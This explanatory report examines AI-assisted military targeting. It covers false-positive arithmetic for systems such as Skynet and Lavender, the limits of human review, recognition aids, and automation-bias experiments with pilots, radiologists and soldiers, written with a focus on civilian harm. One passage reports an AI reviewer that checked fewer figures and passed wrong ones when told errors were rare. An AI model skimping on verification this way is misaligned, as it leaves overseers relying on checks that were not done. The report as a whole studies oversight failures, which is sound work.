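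A low false-positive rate can still produce thousands of false positives when a search is large enough. The US National Security Agency's *Skynet courier detection via machine learning*, a set of slides, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. When set to miss half the couriers, the classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that this rate would produce about 99,000 false positives across all 55 million. More training data cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, which would still produce about 4,400. If 100 of the identifiers belonged to couriers (an invented number) and the classifier caught half of them, about one flag in ninety would be right. The analysts had only seven known courier phones to test on at first, so the share of couriers missed was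 a rough estimate.

### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

The software with the 10 per cent false-positive rate flags 90 per cent of fighters, leaves 90 per cent of civilians unflagged, and classifies 90 per cent of all 100,000 people correctly. A salesman could truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate on any of these grounds. Fewer than one in six of its flags are right, but an officer who heard that description might think nine in ten are. Overall accuracy is especially uninformative when targets are rare, since software that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate in this city.

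Testers can estimate the positive predictive value directly by drawing a random sample of flags and establishing who each person is. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli intelligence unit reached its 90 per cent figure for Lavender by sampling and confirming the system's predictions, so the figure seems to be the share of flags that were right. The estimate depends on how reliably the flags are confirmed. If the people confirming them look at the same records as the software, the test measures agreement with the software more than accuracy.

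A single accuracy figure can also obscure the error that matters most. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor, describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and fifty school buses, it would pick out almost all of the armoured vehicles and about five of the buses. Trumbull suggests using it at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it away from schools, where they are parked. Both steps reduce the harm that the classifier's errors are likely to do, though neither makes it more accurate.

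Error rates can also differ between groups of people. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, point out that software is worse at recognising classes that appear rarely in its data. Suppose one civilian in ten belongs to a minority that the data cover poorly, and the software wrongly flags 46 per cent of them but only 6 per cent of other civilians. The overall false-positive rate is still 10 per cent. Error rates can also change after they are published. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that advertised success rates can be misleading because some systems' performance shifts as they keep learning from new data.

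### Moving the threshold

Classifiers typically give each person or object a score and flag those above a threshold someone has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more targets. Cassady (2019), in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*, works through a radar example in which a target is as likely to be present as absent. At one threshold, the radar detects 80 per cent of targets with a false-positive rate of 35 per cent, so 70 per cent of its detections are genuine. At a higher threshold, it detects 50 per cent of targets with a false-positive rate of 8 per cent, so 86 per cent of its detections are genuine.

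In the city, the lower threshold would flag 1,600 fighters and 34,300 civilians, and the higher one 1,000 fighters and 7,840 civilians. Raising the threshold would take 26,460 civilians off the list but miss 600 more fighters. Fighters are so rare that most flags would be wrong at either threshold. Statistics cannot determine whether to make this trade-off. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) gives the example of an air-defence algorithm whose false alarms might lead a commander to shoot down one of his own pilots, so choosing between detection and false alarms involves values. In targeting, whoever sets the threshold decides, perhaps months before any officer sees a name, how many civilians to put at risk for each additional fighter found.

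A better sensor can make this choice easier. When Cassady raises the strength of the signal relative to the noise from 2 to 3, the operator can detect 94 per cent of targets instead of 63 per cent, with 80 per cent of detections still genuine.

### Adding a reviewer

A person who reviews each recommendation will catch some of the wrong ones. The share of recommendations that are wrong and still get through is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. The error rate here is the share of recommendations that are wrong, not the false-positive rate. If a system is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses 40 per cent of its errors, 8 per cent of all recommendations are wrong and get through. If a better system is wrong only 10 per cent of the time but the reviewer misses 80 per cent of its errors, the result is again 8 per cent, so replacing the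 first system with the second would not make civilians any safer.

Checking a better system less is not necessarily automation bias. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026) models an office worker who checks a machine's drafts until further checking would take more time than it is likely to save. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and a missed error wastes ten hours. By his formula, the worker should check for about 16 minutes if 20 per cent of drafts are wrong and for about 12 minutes if 10 per cent are. In both cases, 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error. That share falls only when the machine is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. A worker who overestimates the machine's reliability stops too early, which looks efficient but lets more errors through.

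Lijo tested this last prediction on an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of drafts, up from none. This result is not direct evidence about people. The model also fits targeting imperfectly, because nobody can equate a wrongful death to a number of minutes, and a mistake harms the family in the house, not the reviewer.

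Reviewers also reject recommendations that are right. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 people as targets, of whom 800 are fighters and 200 are civilians, and the reviewer misses 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct recommendations. She approves 80 civilians and 720 fighters. The civilians make up 10 per cent of her approved list and 8 per cent of all the recommendations. A stricter reviewer who misses only 20 per cent of the errors but rejects 30 per cent of the correct recommendations approves 40 civilians and 560 fighters, which is half as many civilians but also 160 fewer fighters. When a tool warns that civilians are in a building, wrongly rejecting its output is the dangerous error, because the attack may go ahead with people inside.

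Human review cannot easily make up for a system whose flags are mostly wrong. In the city, a reviewer who missed 40 per cent of the 9,800 wrong flags would approve 3,920 civilians as targets, along with at most 1,800 fighters. For nine in ten of the people she approved to be fighters, she could miss no more than about 2 per cent of the wrong flags.

### A second look at the same evidence

The share of errors a reviewer misses has to be measured on the errors of the system she reviews. A force cannot measure how well she judges targets in general and assume that she will do as well on the machine's mistakes, since she and the machine may get the same cases wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical medical example in which a doctor is wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and a model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be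 wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but an audit finds 1.5 per cent, about twice as many. The paper also cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program were run on a million tests and failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

In targeting, the overlap is likely to be greatest when the reviewer has only the data the machine used. Suppose software flags a baker because his phone is often at an address that fighters use, where he delivers bread. An officer who opens the file sees the same visits and finds the flag convincing. She might catch a clerical error, such as a record attached to the wrong man, but she can't learn from the file that he goes there to deliver bread.

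Suppose that 200 recommendations are wrong, 100 because of clerical errors visible in the file and 100 because the data are misleading. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the clerical errors and 10 per cent of the misleading cases misses 100 of the 200. A second reviewer who is just as good and reads the same file catches only 18 of the remaining 100, not half, because 81 of the 90 misleading cases that the first reviewer missed also get past the second. That leaves 82 errors. If a patrol instead visits the addresses and catches half of each kind of error, 50 remain. The patrol and the second reviewer would each catch half of the original 200, but the patrol catches more of the errors the first reviewer missed because it has new evidence.

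*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on software that reviews computer code, describes an extreme case in which two checkers with the same blind spots miss nearly as much together as either does alone. Adding signatures to a target folder may therefore catch few additional errors if the people signing share the same blind spots.

Some errors are omissions, which a reviewer cannot see in the output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting, where a reader can look up a citation that a machine invented but cannot tell from the draft which important case it left out. A targeting officer can likewise check the three people marked on a thermal image, but she cannot tell from it that there is a family in the cellar. To find them, she has to repeat some of the search by other means.

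### What review costs in time

One reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can get through 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours. At two hours per target, the same list takes 2,000 person-hours, or fifty 40-hour weeks for one person and ten eight-hour days for a team of 25. The longer review takes 360 times as much staff time, so a force that adopts software to produce targets faster has a strong incentive to cut review time.

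False positives take up much of this time. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a rate of 12 alerts an hour for analysts who investigate possible intrusions into computer networks. At that pace, the city's 11,600 flags would take about 967 hours, including 817 spent on civilians. Reducing the false-positive rate from 10 to 1 per cent would cut the total to about 232 hours. A more accurate system can leave time for more careful review of each person, provided that the force does not use the time saved on more targets. Viveros Álvarez warns that even a low margin of error endangers thousands of civilians when a system supplies targets at an unprecedented rate. If 5 per cent of the names are wrong, a list of 100 contains five civilians and a list of 20,000 contains 1,000.

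More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something. Two hours with the baker's phone record may be little better than two minutes, but a patrol or an informant could perhaps explain his visits within those two hours. Twenty seconds is too short for any of this, and a force that deliberately set that pace cannot use it as an excuse, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

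### Where the arithmetic stops

These calculations assume that the labels in the test data are correct. If tax clerks are labelled as fighters, every clerk the software flags counts as a correct identification. Even a correct label may be out of date by the time of an attack.

Even a sound probability does not by itself establish permission to attack, because the Protocol presumes civilian status in case of doubt but sets no percentage for that doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a fixed threshold, and they propose a different way to think about how uncertainty bears on the rules. It is very hard to claim that a flag alone removes the doubt when the figure is something like 15.5 per cent, though lawyers could disagree about 90 per cent.

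For proportionality, better numbers improve the commander's forecasts but do not settle whether the expected harm would be excessive.

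## Experiments on sensors and aids that help people detect and identify targets

Experimenters can measure whether a sensor or aid makes people more accurate by showing them similar targets with and without it. They usually separate three steps. Detection is noticing that something is there, recognition is telling what class of thing it is, such as a person or a truck, and identification is telling which one it is, such as an enemy or a friendly soldier. An aid may improve one step without changing the others.

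### How the aids work

A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a warm person stands out against cold ground at night. The image lacks colour and usually does not show the details of a face or badge, and the camera does not work through walls. In the 1950s John Johnson, a US Army engineer, developed a rule of thumb for the resolution an observer needs. For half of observers to succeed, the image must resolve about one pair of light and dark lines across the target's narrower side for detection, four for recognition and 6.4 for identification. By this rule, an observer whose camera lets her detect a man at two kilometres can identify him only within about 300 metres. Identification here means telling similar-looking objects apart, which does not establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

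Persistent video from a drone that circles for ten hours can show who sleeps in a house, when the children leave and whether the men who arrived at night have gone. But a camera zoomed in on one car does not show what is happening at the house, and a crew can misread what it sees even after hours of watching, as happened before the Kabul strike of August 2021.

Change detection compares satellite images of the same place taken on two dates. Software aligns the images, corrects for differences in brightness and angle, and marks what differs, such as fresh earth, new vehicle tracks or a missing roof. Shadows, snow and crops also produce differences, so an analyst has to sort the important changes from the rest. The comparison can show her that a building no longer matches its target folder, but not what happened between the two dates or why.

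Friendly-force identification began with simple markings. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72. US forces in that war used lights and heat-reflecting tape to identify each other, but these also made them easier for the enemy to find. Later systems exchange coded signals. A soldier points a laser at a figure, and if the figure is wearing a working transponder, it sends back a coded reply and the soldier's device reports a friend. Otherwise the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, an ally without the equipment or a friend with a flat battery.

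For aided target recognition, developers train a program on pictures in which people have labelled tanks, trucks and soldiers. The program then marks similar shapes in new pictures, often with a score. An augmented-reality display can place the mark over the object in a soldier's own view. The display must track where the soldier's head is pointing, and a small error can put the mark on a neighbouring house.

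### Telling friends from enemies

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested a simulated aid for identifying friendly soldiers in a live-fire experiment. Twelve US military police soldiers fired at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each run had ten enemies in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friends in the standard US pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light, the last being close to dusk. They fired without the aid, with a version that recognised all five friends, and with one that recognised only three. Kogler told them each time which version they had.

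Without the aid, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot at an average of 3.4 of the five friendly targets. With the perfect aid, they shot at none of 180 friendly targets in any light. The 60 per cent aid clearly reduced friendly fire only in the darkest goggles, although a trial with twelve people could easily miss a modest benefit in better light. The aid did not make the soldiers noticeably slower or more hesitant. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten in every condition, and they first fired at enemies after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 without. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds, but they made up the time by deciding faster.

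After each run, the soldiers said they had relied mainly on their eyes when wearing the clear goggles and mainly on the aid when wearing the dark ones. Their answers did not differ significantly between the perfect aid and the 60 per cent one, even though they knew which they were using. Relying on the aid in the dark is sensible up to a point, but soldiers are also least able to notice its errors there.

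The perfect aid's result depends heavily on who was on the range. Every figure was a friend or an enemy, so when the perfect aid reported "unknown", the figure was certain to be an enemy. The 60 per cent aid produced twelve "unknown" results in each run, for ten enemies and two friends, so 83 per cent of them were enemies. If twenty civilians had also been on the range, that share would have fallen to 31 per cent. With the perfect aid it would have been only 33 per cent, because civilians do not carry transponders and would also have been reported as "unknown". An aid of this kind can save friendly soldiers without protecting civilians.

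Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, examined how people use the "unknown" result. Twenty-four participants shot at targets in a simulation, with and without an aid whose reliability varied, and the experimenters told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance using signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, or how well a person can tell enemies from friends, from response bias, or how much evidence the person requires before treating someone as an enemy. A count of errors combines the two.

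The theory also gives the amount of evidence she ought to demand. She should fire only if what she sees is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend by at least this factor:

threshold = (odds that the target is a friend) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of missing an enemy)

Suppose two in three "unknown" targets are enemies, so the odds that one is a friend are 1 to 2. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and she should fire even at a figure that looks somewhat more like a friend. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad, the threshold is 5, and she needs a clear view of an enemy uniform before firing. When four in five "unknown" targets are enemies, the two thresholds fall to 0.25 and 2.5. A person who uses the aid well therefore changes her threshold when the aid's reliability changes.

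Participants who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately than those who had to guess. This supports telling soldiers the reliability figure, if one is available that is valid for the place where they are fighting. Participants' trust in the aid correlated with how much they relied on it, but their belief about its reliability did not, which is a reason to measure how people use an aid as well as what they think of it.

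An earlier experiment found people much less responsive to an aid's reliability. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, showed college students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, some with a camouflaged soldier in them. A detection aid was right 60, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. According to Kogler, the students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was very unreliable, and were not especially sensitive to how reliable it was. A student at a screen has little to lose by accepting a wrong answer, and Dzindolet and colleagues called for tests under more realistic stress, which Kogler's live-fire trial was partly designed to provide.

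### Markers, and what people miss beside them

A marker draws the user's attention to one place, which helps only if the important thing is there. The University of Illinois studied this problem in a series of experiments for the US Army, including *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), a study of helmet-mounted displays. Across the series, markers in the wearer's view worked better than the same information on a display he had to look down at. But the overlaid imagery made small unmarked targets harder to detect.

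In a later experiment, described in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked sixteen military personnel to find targets camouflaged in simulated terrain while matching the terrain to a map. Some targets had a cue pointing to them. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only partly reliable, people noticed more of the unexpected objects that appeared along with a cued one, apparently because they kept searching. This means that even an accurate marker can cause omission errors, as when a soldier looks at a correctly marked rocket launcher and doesn't see the boy behind it.

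Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared two faults in displays that mark targets with icons. They asked 140 civilians, some of them students and the rest paid workers recruited online, to click on every tank in computer-generated grassland, where tank icons hovered over objects. One group's display left some tanks unmarked, while the other's marked every tank but also some houses. Each participant used six versions of the display, with reliability ranging from 25 to 100 per cent, and also searched some scenes without icons.

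When icons were missing, people searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves, so they never did worse than without the display. But even a fairly small number of false icons caused people to miss more tanks and click on more houses than with no icons at all. Overall, the group with false icons was more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something else. Distance made both errors worse. The group with false icons also spent less time on each scene as the number of false icons increased, which Monfort and colleagues interpret as giving up.

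The misses are odd, because every tank in those scenes had an icon, so a participant who clicked on all the icons would have found every tank. The experiment's design may partly explain them. At 25 per cent reliability, the group with missing icons had 36 tanks to find, but the group with false icons had only nine, along with 27 marked houses. People tend to miss rare things more often, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm that false icons do by distracting people. Monfort and colleagues also cite studies in which false alarms and misses did similar damage.

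The two groups had similar levels of trust but performed very differently, so a soldier's confidence in such a display is a poor guide to whether it helps him. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates of an aid's reliability change with experience and with how noticeable its errors are.

Missing markers were harmless in Monfort's study, but Yeh's participants overlooked unmarked objects. The difference is probably in what they were looking for. Monfort's participants knew that some tanks had no icon and that their job was to find them, while Yeh's missed objects they did not expect. A soldier searching for rocket launchers with a display that marks them may therefore still find unmarked launchers but overlook people standing nearby. An army that wants him to notice civilians would have to make looking for them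 part of his task.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for simulated people in an immersive virtual environment. They searched by day and by night, with and without a system that highlighted the people. The system improved detection, especially at night, and the soldiers were better at telling friends from enemies when the system had highlighted the person.

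The system highlighted people without indicating whether they were hostile. In some conditions it was more likely to highlight enemies than friends, and in others the reverse, so a highlight was weak evidence of identity. When the system was more likely to highlight enemies, the soldiers became readier to call a highlighted person an enemy, but they adjusted less than the ideal calculation required. This caution would have made them somewhat less accurate in the simulation, but it could be an advantage in a village, where a detector trained mainly on pictures of fighters may highlight anyone who stands like one.

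Most of these experiments are old, and the displays of 2000 were crude, but the limits on human attention have presumably changed less than displays have. More recent studies use larger scenes. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025) tested cues to objects inside and outside the viewer's immediate field of view. In *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment*, Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025) had people search all around themselves for several targets among distractors. Both settings resemble a soldier's surroundings more than a single picture does, but neither study used a military task.

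Published experiments that give soldiers a working machine-learning detector appear to be rare. In the military experiments described here, the researchers chose when the aid would fail. A trained classifier tends to fail in patterns, such as overlooking everyone who is lying down or labelling every drilling rig a launcher, and it may do so in the same poor images that people find hard. Monfort's participants compensated for missing icons on tanks that stood in plain view, but they might not have if the display had missed only the tanks that were hard to see.

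### Showing the situation or recommending an action

The aids described so far give users information about the world and leave them to decide what to do. Two experiments compared such aids with aids that recommend an action.

In Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990), participants in a simulated air-defence task had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An aid that was sometimes wrong gave some participants information about an aircraft's status and others a recommendation. Its mistakes reduced performance more among those who received the recommendation. Participants given only status information still had to decide what to do, which gave them a chance to notice inconsistencies.

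Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave eighteen participants a "sensor-to-shooter" task, pairing enemy targets with the friendly units best placed to fire on them. One form of the aid listed the relevant information, and three others recommended pairings in different ways. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. When it was right, participants decided faster than they did without it. When the 80 per cent aid was wrong, their accuracy fell more with any of the three forms that recommended pairings than with the list. With the 60 per cent aid, wrong information and wrong recommendations both reduced accuracy.

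So an aid that informs tends to do less damage when it is wrong, at least if it is usually right and the user can inspect the data behind it. The second condition matters a great deal. Kogler points out that the friend-identifier never recommends shooting, since "unknown" leaves the decision to the soldier. But in the dark his soldiers had little else to go on, and he attributes the friendly fire with the 60 per cent aid to their shooting at friends it had reported as "unknown". That reading served as information in bright light, but it worked much like an order to fire when soldiers wore the darkest goggles. A targeting officer is in a similar position when given a name labelled "probable fighter", no access to the records behind it and twenty seconds to decide.

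The comparison also does not show which aid would save more lives overall, because that depends partly on how often each aid is wrong. Designers choosing between them need to know the error rates of both when people are using them.

### Holding fire, and what the simulated targets lack

Better detection does not necessarily reduce wrongful shootings. Suppose ten farmers are on a hillside at night. A patrol without thermal sights notices two of them, and one with thermal sights notices nine. If each patrol mistakes one in five of the people it sees for a fighter, the first misidentifies 0.4 farmers on average and the second 1.8. The sights reduce the danger only if they also improve identification enough, or if the patrol uses the time it gains to find out more. However, the patrol with thermal sights is also far more likely to notice farmers standing next to a real target, and so to call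 off an attack that would kill them.

The experiments suggest that aids can improve identification, but none tested whether seeing bystanders more clearly makes someone more willing to cancel an attack on a lawful target, because the tasks did not include that choice. Kogler's perfect aid led soldiers to hold fire at friends, and the soldiers in Reiner's experiment identified people more accurately when the system highlighted them. False icons, however, led Monfort's participants to click on more houses.

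The experiments also settled in advance most of what a targeter has to judge. On Kogler's range, the camouflage pattern determined who was an enemy, much as a uniform does in a war between regular armies. No silhouette represented someone surrendering, someone carrying a rifle to guard a shop, or someone who had stopped being a fighter. Two-thirds of the figures were enemies, a far higher proportion than a targeter would find in most towns. The soldiers were told to minimise "friendly and non-combatant engagements", but no target represented a non-combatant, so the trial could not measure whether they avoided shooting non-combatants.

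The experiments also differ from the law in how they treat doubt. Participants usually cannot wait for another drone or ask a patrol what it has seen, although Article 57 may require those checks. On Kogler's range, a soldier who held fire because he was unsure was scored as missing a threat if the figure turned out to be an enemy, whereas the Protocol's presumption of civilian status can require him to hold fire.

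## Experiments on people who follow wrong advice

A targeter may accept a wrong recommendation because no evidence available to her contradicts it, or because she neglects evidence that does. Only the second is automation bias. To study it, psychologists usually give people an aid that is right most of the time, make it fail on chosen occasions, and give them access to evidence of the failure.

### The cockpit experiments

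The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began this research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring in airliners. Their 1996 chapter *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* described automation bias as using a machine as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a short cut that spares people from looking for themselves.

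*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the experiment behind *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch gauges and a map, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

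Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and recommended the wrong response to six others. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although they could have found the errors by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

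Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. The abstract by Skitka and colleagues states that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, Skitka reports more correct responses with the aid (88.7) than without it (83.7). The aided students gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other twelve. At those rates, the advantage would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about one event in five, assuming the students had not started checking the aid more.

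The aid improved the students' overall score but made them much worse at catching its failures. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A total of correct responses counts every event equally, which makes sense for a simulator task but not for a target list that includes both empty warehouses and occupied homes.

Professional pilots have made the same kinds of errors as students. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens, through simulated flights and found both omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If targeters do the same, an officer who approved a strike because of a software label could sincerely tell investigators that he had seen a weapon in the video.

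### Why people stop checking

One proposed cause is that people search for less information once a machine has given them an answer. Skitka distinguishes this from looking at the other evidence but discounting it in favour of the machine's answer. Extra time could help an officer who never opened the video avoid the error, but perhaps not one who watched it and explained away what he saw.

Another proposed cause is how people divide their attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that attention underlies both automation bias and complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine. People with several tasks tend to shift their attention away from the one a machine is handling. This is often sensible, since a machine that needed constant watching would save no work. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect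 experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or instructions do not remove them.

Heavy workload cannot fully explain automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid did no better with the joystick than the others, so they do not seem to have shifted the attention they saved to that task, which demanded the most. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), a review of earlier studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found the bias in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to check. An analyst who only reviews nominated targets could therefore still show it, especially if checking a name means piecing together phone records, imagery and reports from several databases.

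People may also defer to a machine because they think it more competent than themselves, but their stated opinions do not always fit this explanation. The students in Skitka's experiment thought that about 82 per cent of the aid's recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

Responsibility may matter more. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered this question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than what had led them to do it. Mosier and colleagues similarly found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But when the researchers made some pilots more accountable,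 performance did not change significantly. This weakens an argument Coco mentions for criminal liability for negligence, that people who expect to answer for a decision will check the machine more carefully.

A second person does not necessarily help either. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. The co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a second person whose only job was to check. But many people who countersign a target folder also have other work.

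Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it lumps together mechanisms that may need different remedies. Suppose the software fails to mark a family in a courtyard, and an analyst overlooks them too. She may not have looked at the courtyard. Or she may have seen vague shapes and taken the missing mark as evidence that they were not people, which is reasonable if the software rarely misses anyone. Telling her to concentrate would address only the first mistake. To avoid the second, she would need to know how often the software misses people in such images.

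Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was constantly and highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people who check a dependable aid keep finding nothing wrong, so checking comes to seem pointless, while people whose aid has bad spells catch mistakes and keep checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take the finding to suggest that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. However, the comparison was between steady and varying accuracy, so it does not isolate the effect of a higher average.

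It also concerns how people handle an aid's failures, not how many errors they make in total. The total depends on how often the aid fails too, so a reliable aid can be safer overall even though its user is less likely to stop any particular mistake.

Time pressure probably makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied the aviation research to military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that once a computer has produced a solution, people tend to disregard contradictory information or not search for it, and that short deadlines can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command and control, where circumstances keep changing and no aid can be perfectly reliable. In her later article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision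 Support System Interface Design*, she accepted that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low probability of failure. Few targeting decisions are of that kind. Her 2004 paper relies mainly on existing research and does not measure how much worse people become as they have less time to decide.

### Radiologists and other experts

Radiologists are a useful comparison for image analysts because both look for small signs in poor images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists were right in 79.7 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8 per cent when it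 was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestions were wrong. The fall of 60 percentage points overstates the harm done by bad advice, because the higher figures come from cases with correct suggestions, which presumably helped, and not from radiologists working alone. The harm was probably still large, since it is hard to believe that unaided radiologists would have been right in only a fifth of cases.

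*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers judged the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced. The result is more encouraging for experts, but each group must have had only a few people.

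In one of Mosier's studies, however, the more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Years of flying with dependable automation may teach a pilot that it seldom needs checking. This differs from the experience a radiologist gains by reading scans, which teaches them what an aneurysm looks like. A targeting officer gains both kinds of experience, and an army cannot assume that the officer's skill at interpreting images will outweigh their trust in the automation.

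Training in AI literacy may not stop people from following wrong advice either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had received such training. He considers the evidence of harm from relying on AI weaker than the evidence that AI helps with well-defined detection tasks. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

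The Swedish trial is consistent with Dratsch's experiment, because wrong suggestions can badly mislead the people who receive them and still be rare enough for the aid to save lives overall. But hospitals can follow up the women they screen and count the cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed. An armed force often cannot establish who was in a building it has destroyed, so it may not know whether its software is reliable enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm from wrong suggestions.

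People may keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of light and dark cells. The correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Half the students saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which was right in 50 of 60 cases but always wrong about samples with one mix of colours. On average, the assisted students misclassified 2.21 of those ten samples, compared with 0.69 for the unassisted students. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the AI continued to make its error after the researchers took it away.

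An analyst who has worked alongside targeting software for months may therefore not be an independent check on it, even if she reviews a case without seeing its output. There is also some evidence for the loss of skill that Dorsey predicts among commanders. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

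### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice on whether to fire a missile. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for two-thirds of a second each. A tick marked enemies, and a tilde marked civilian allies. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire.

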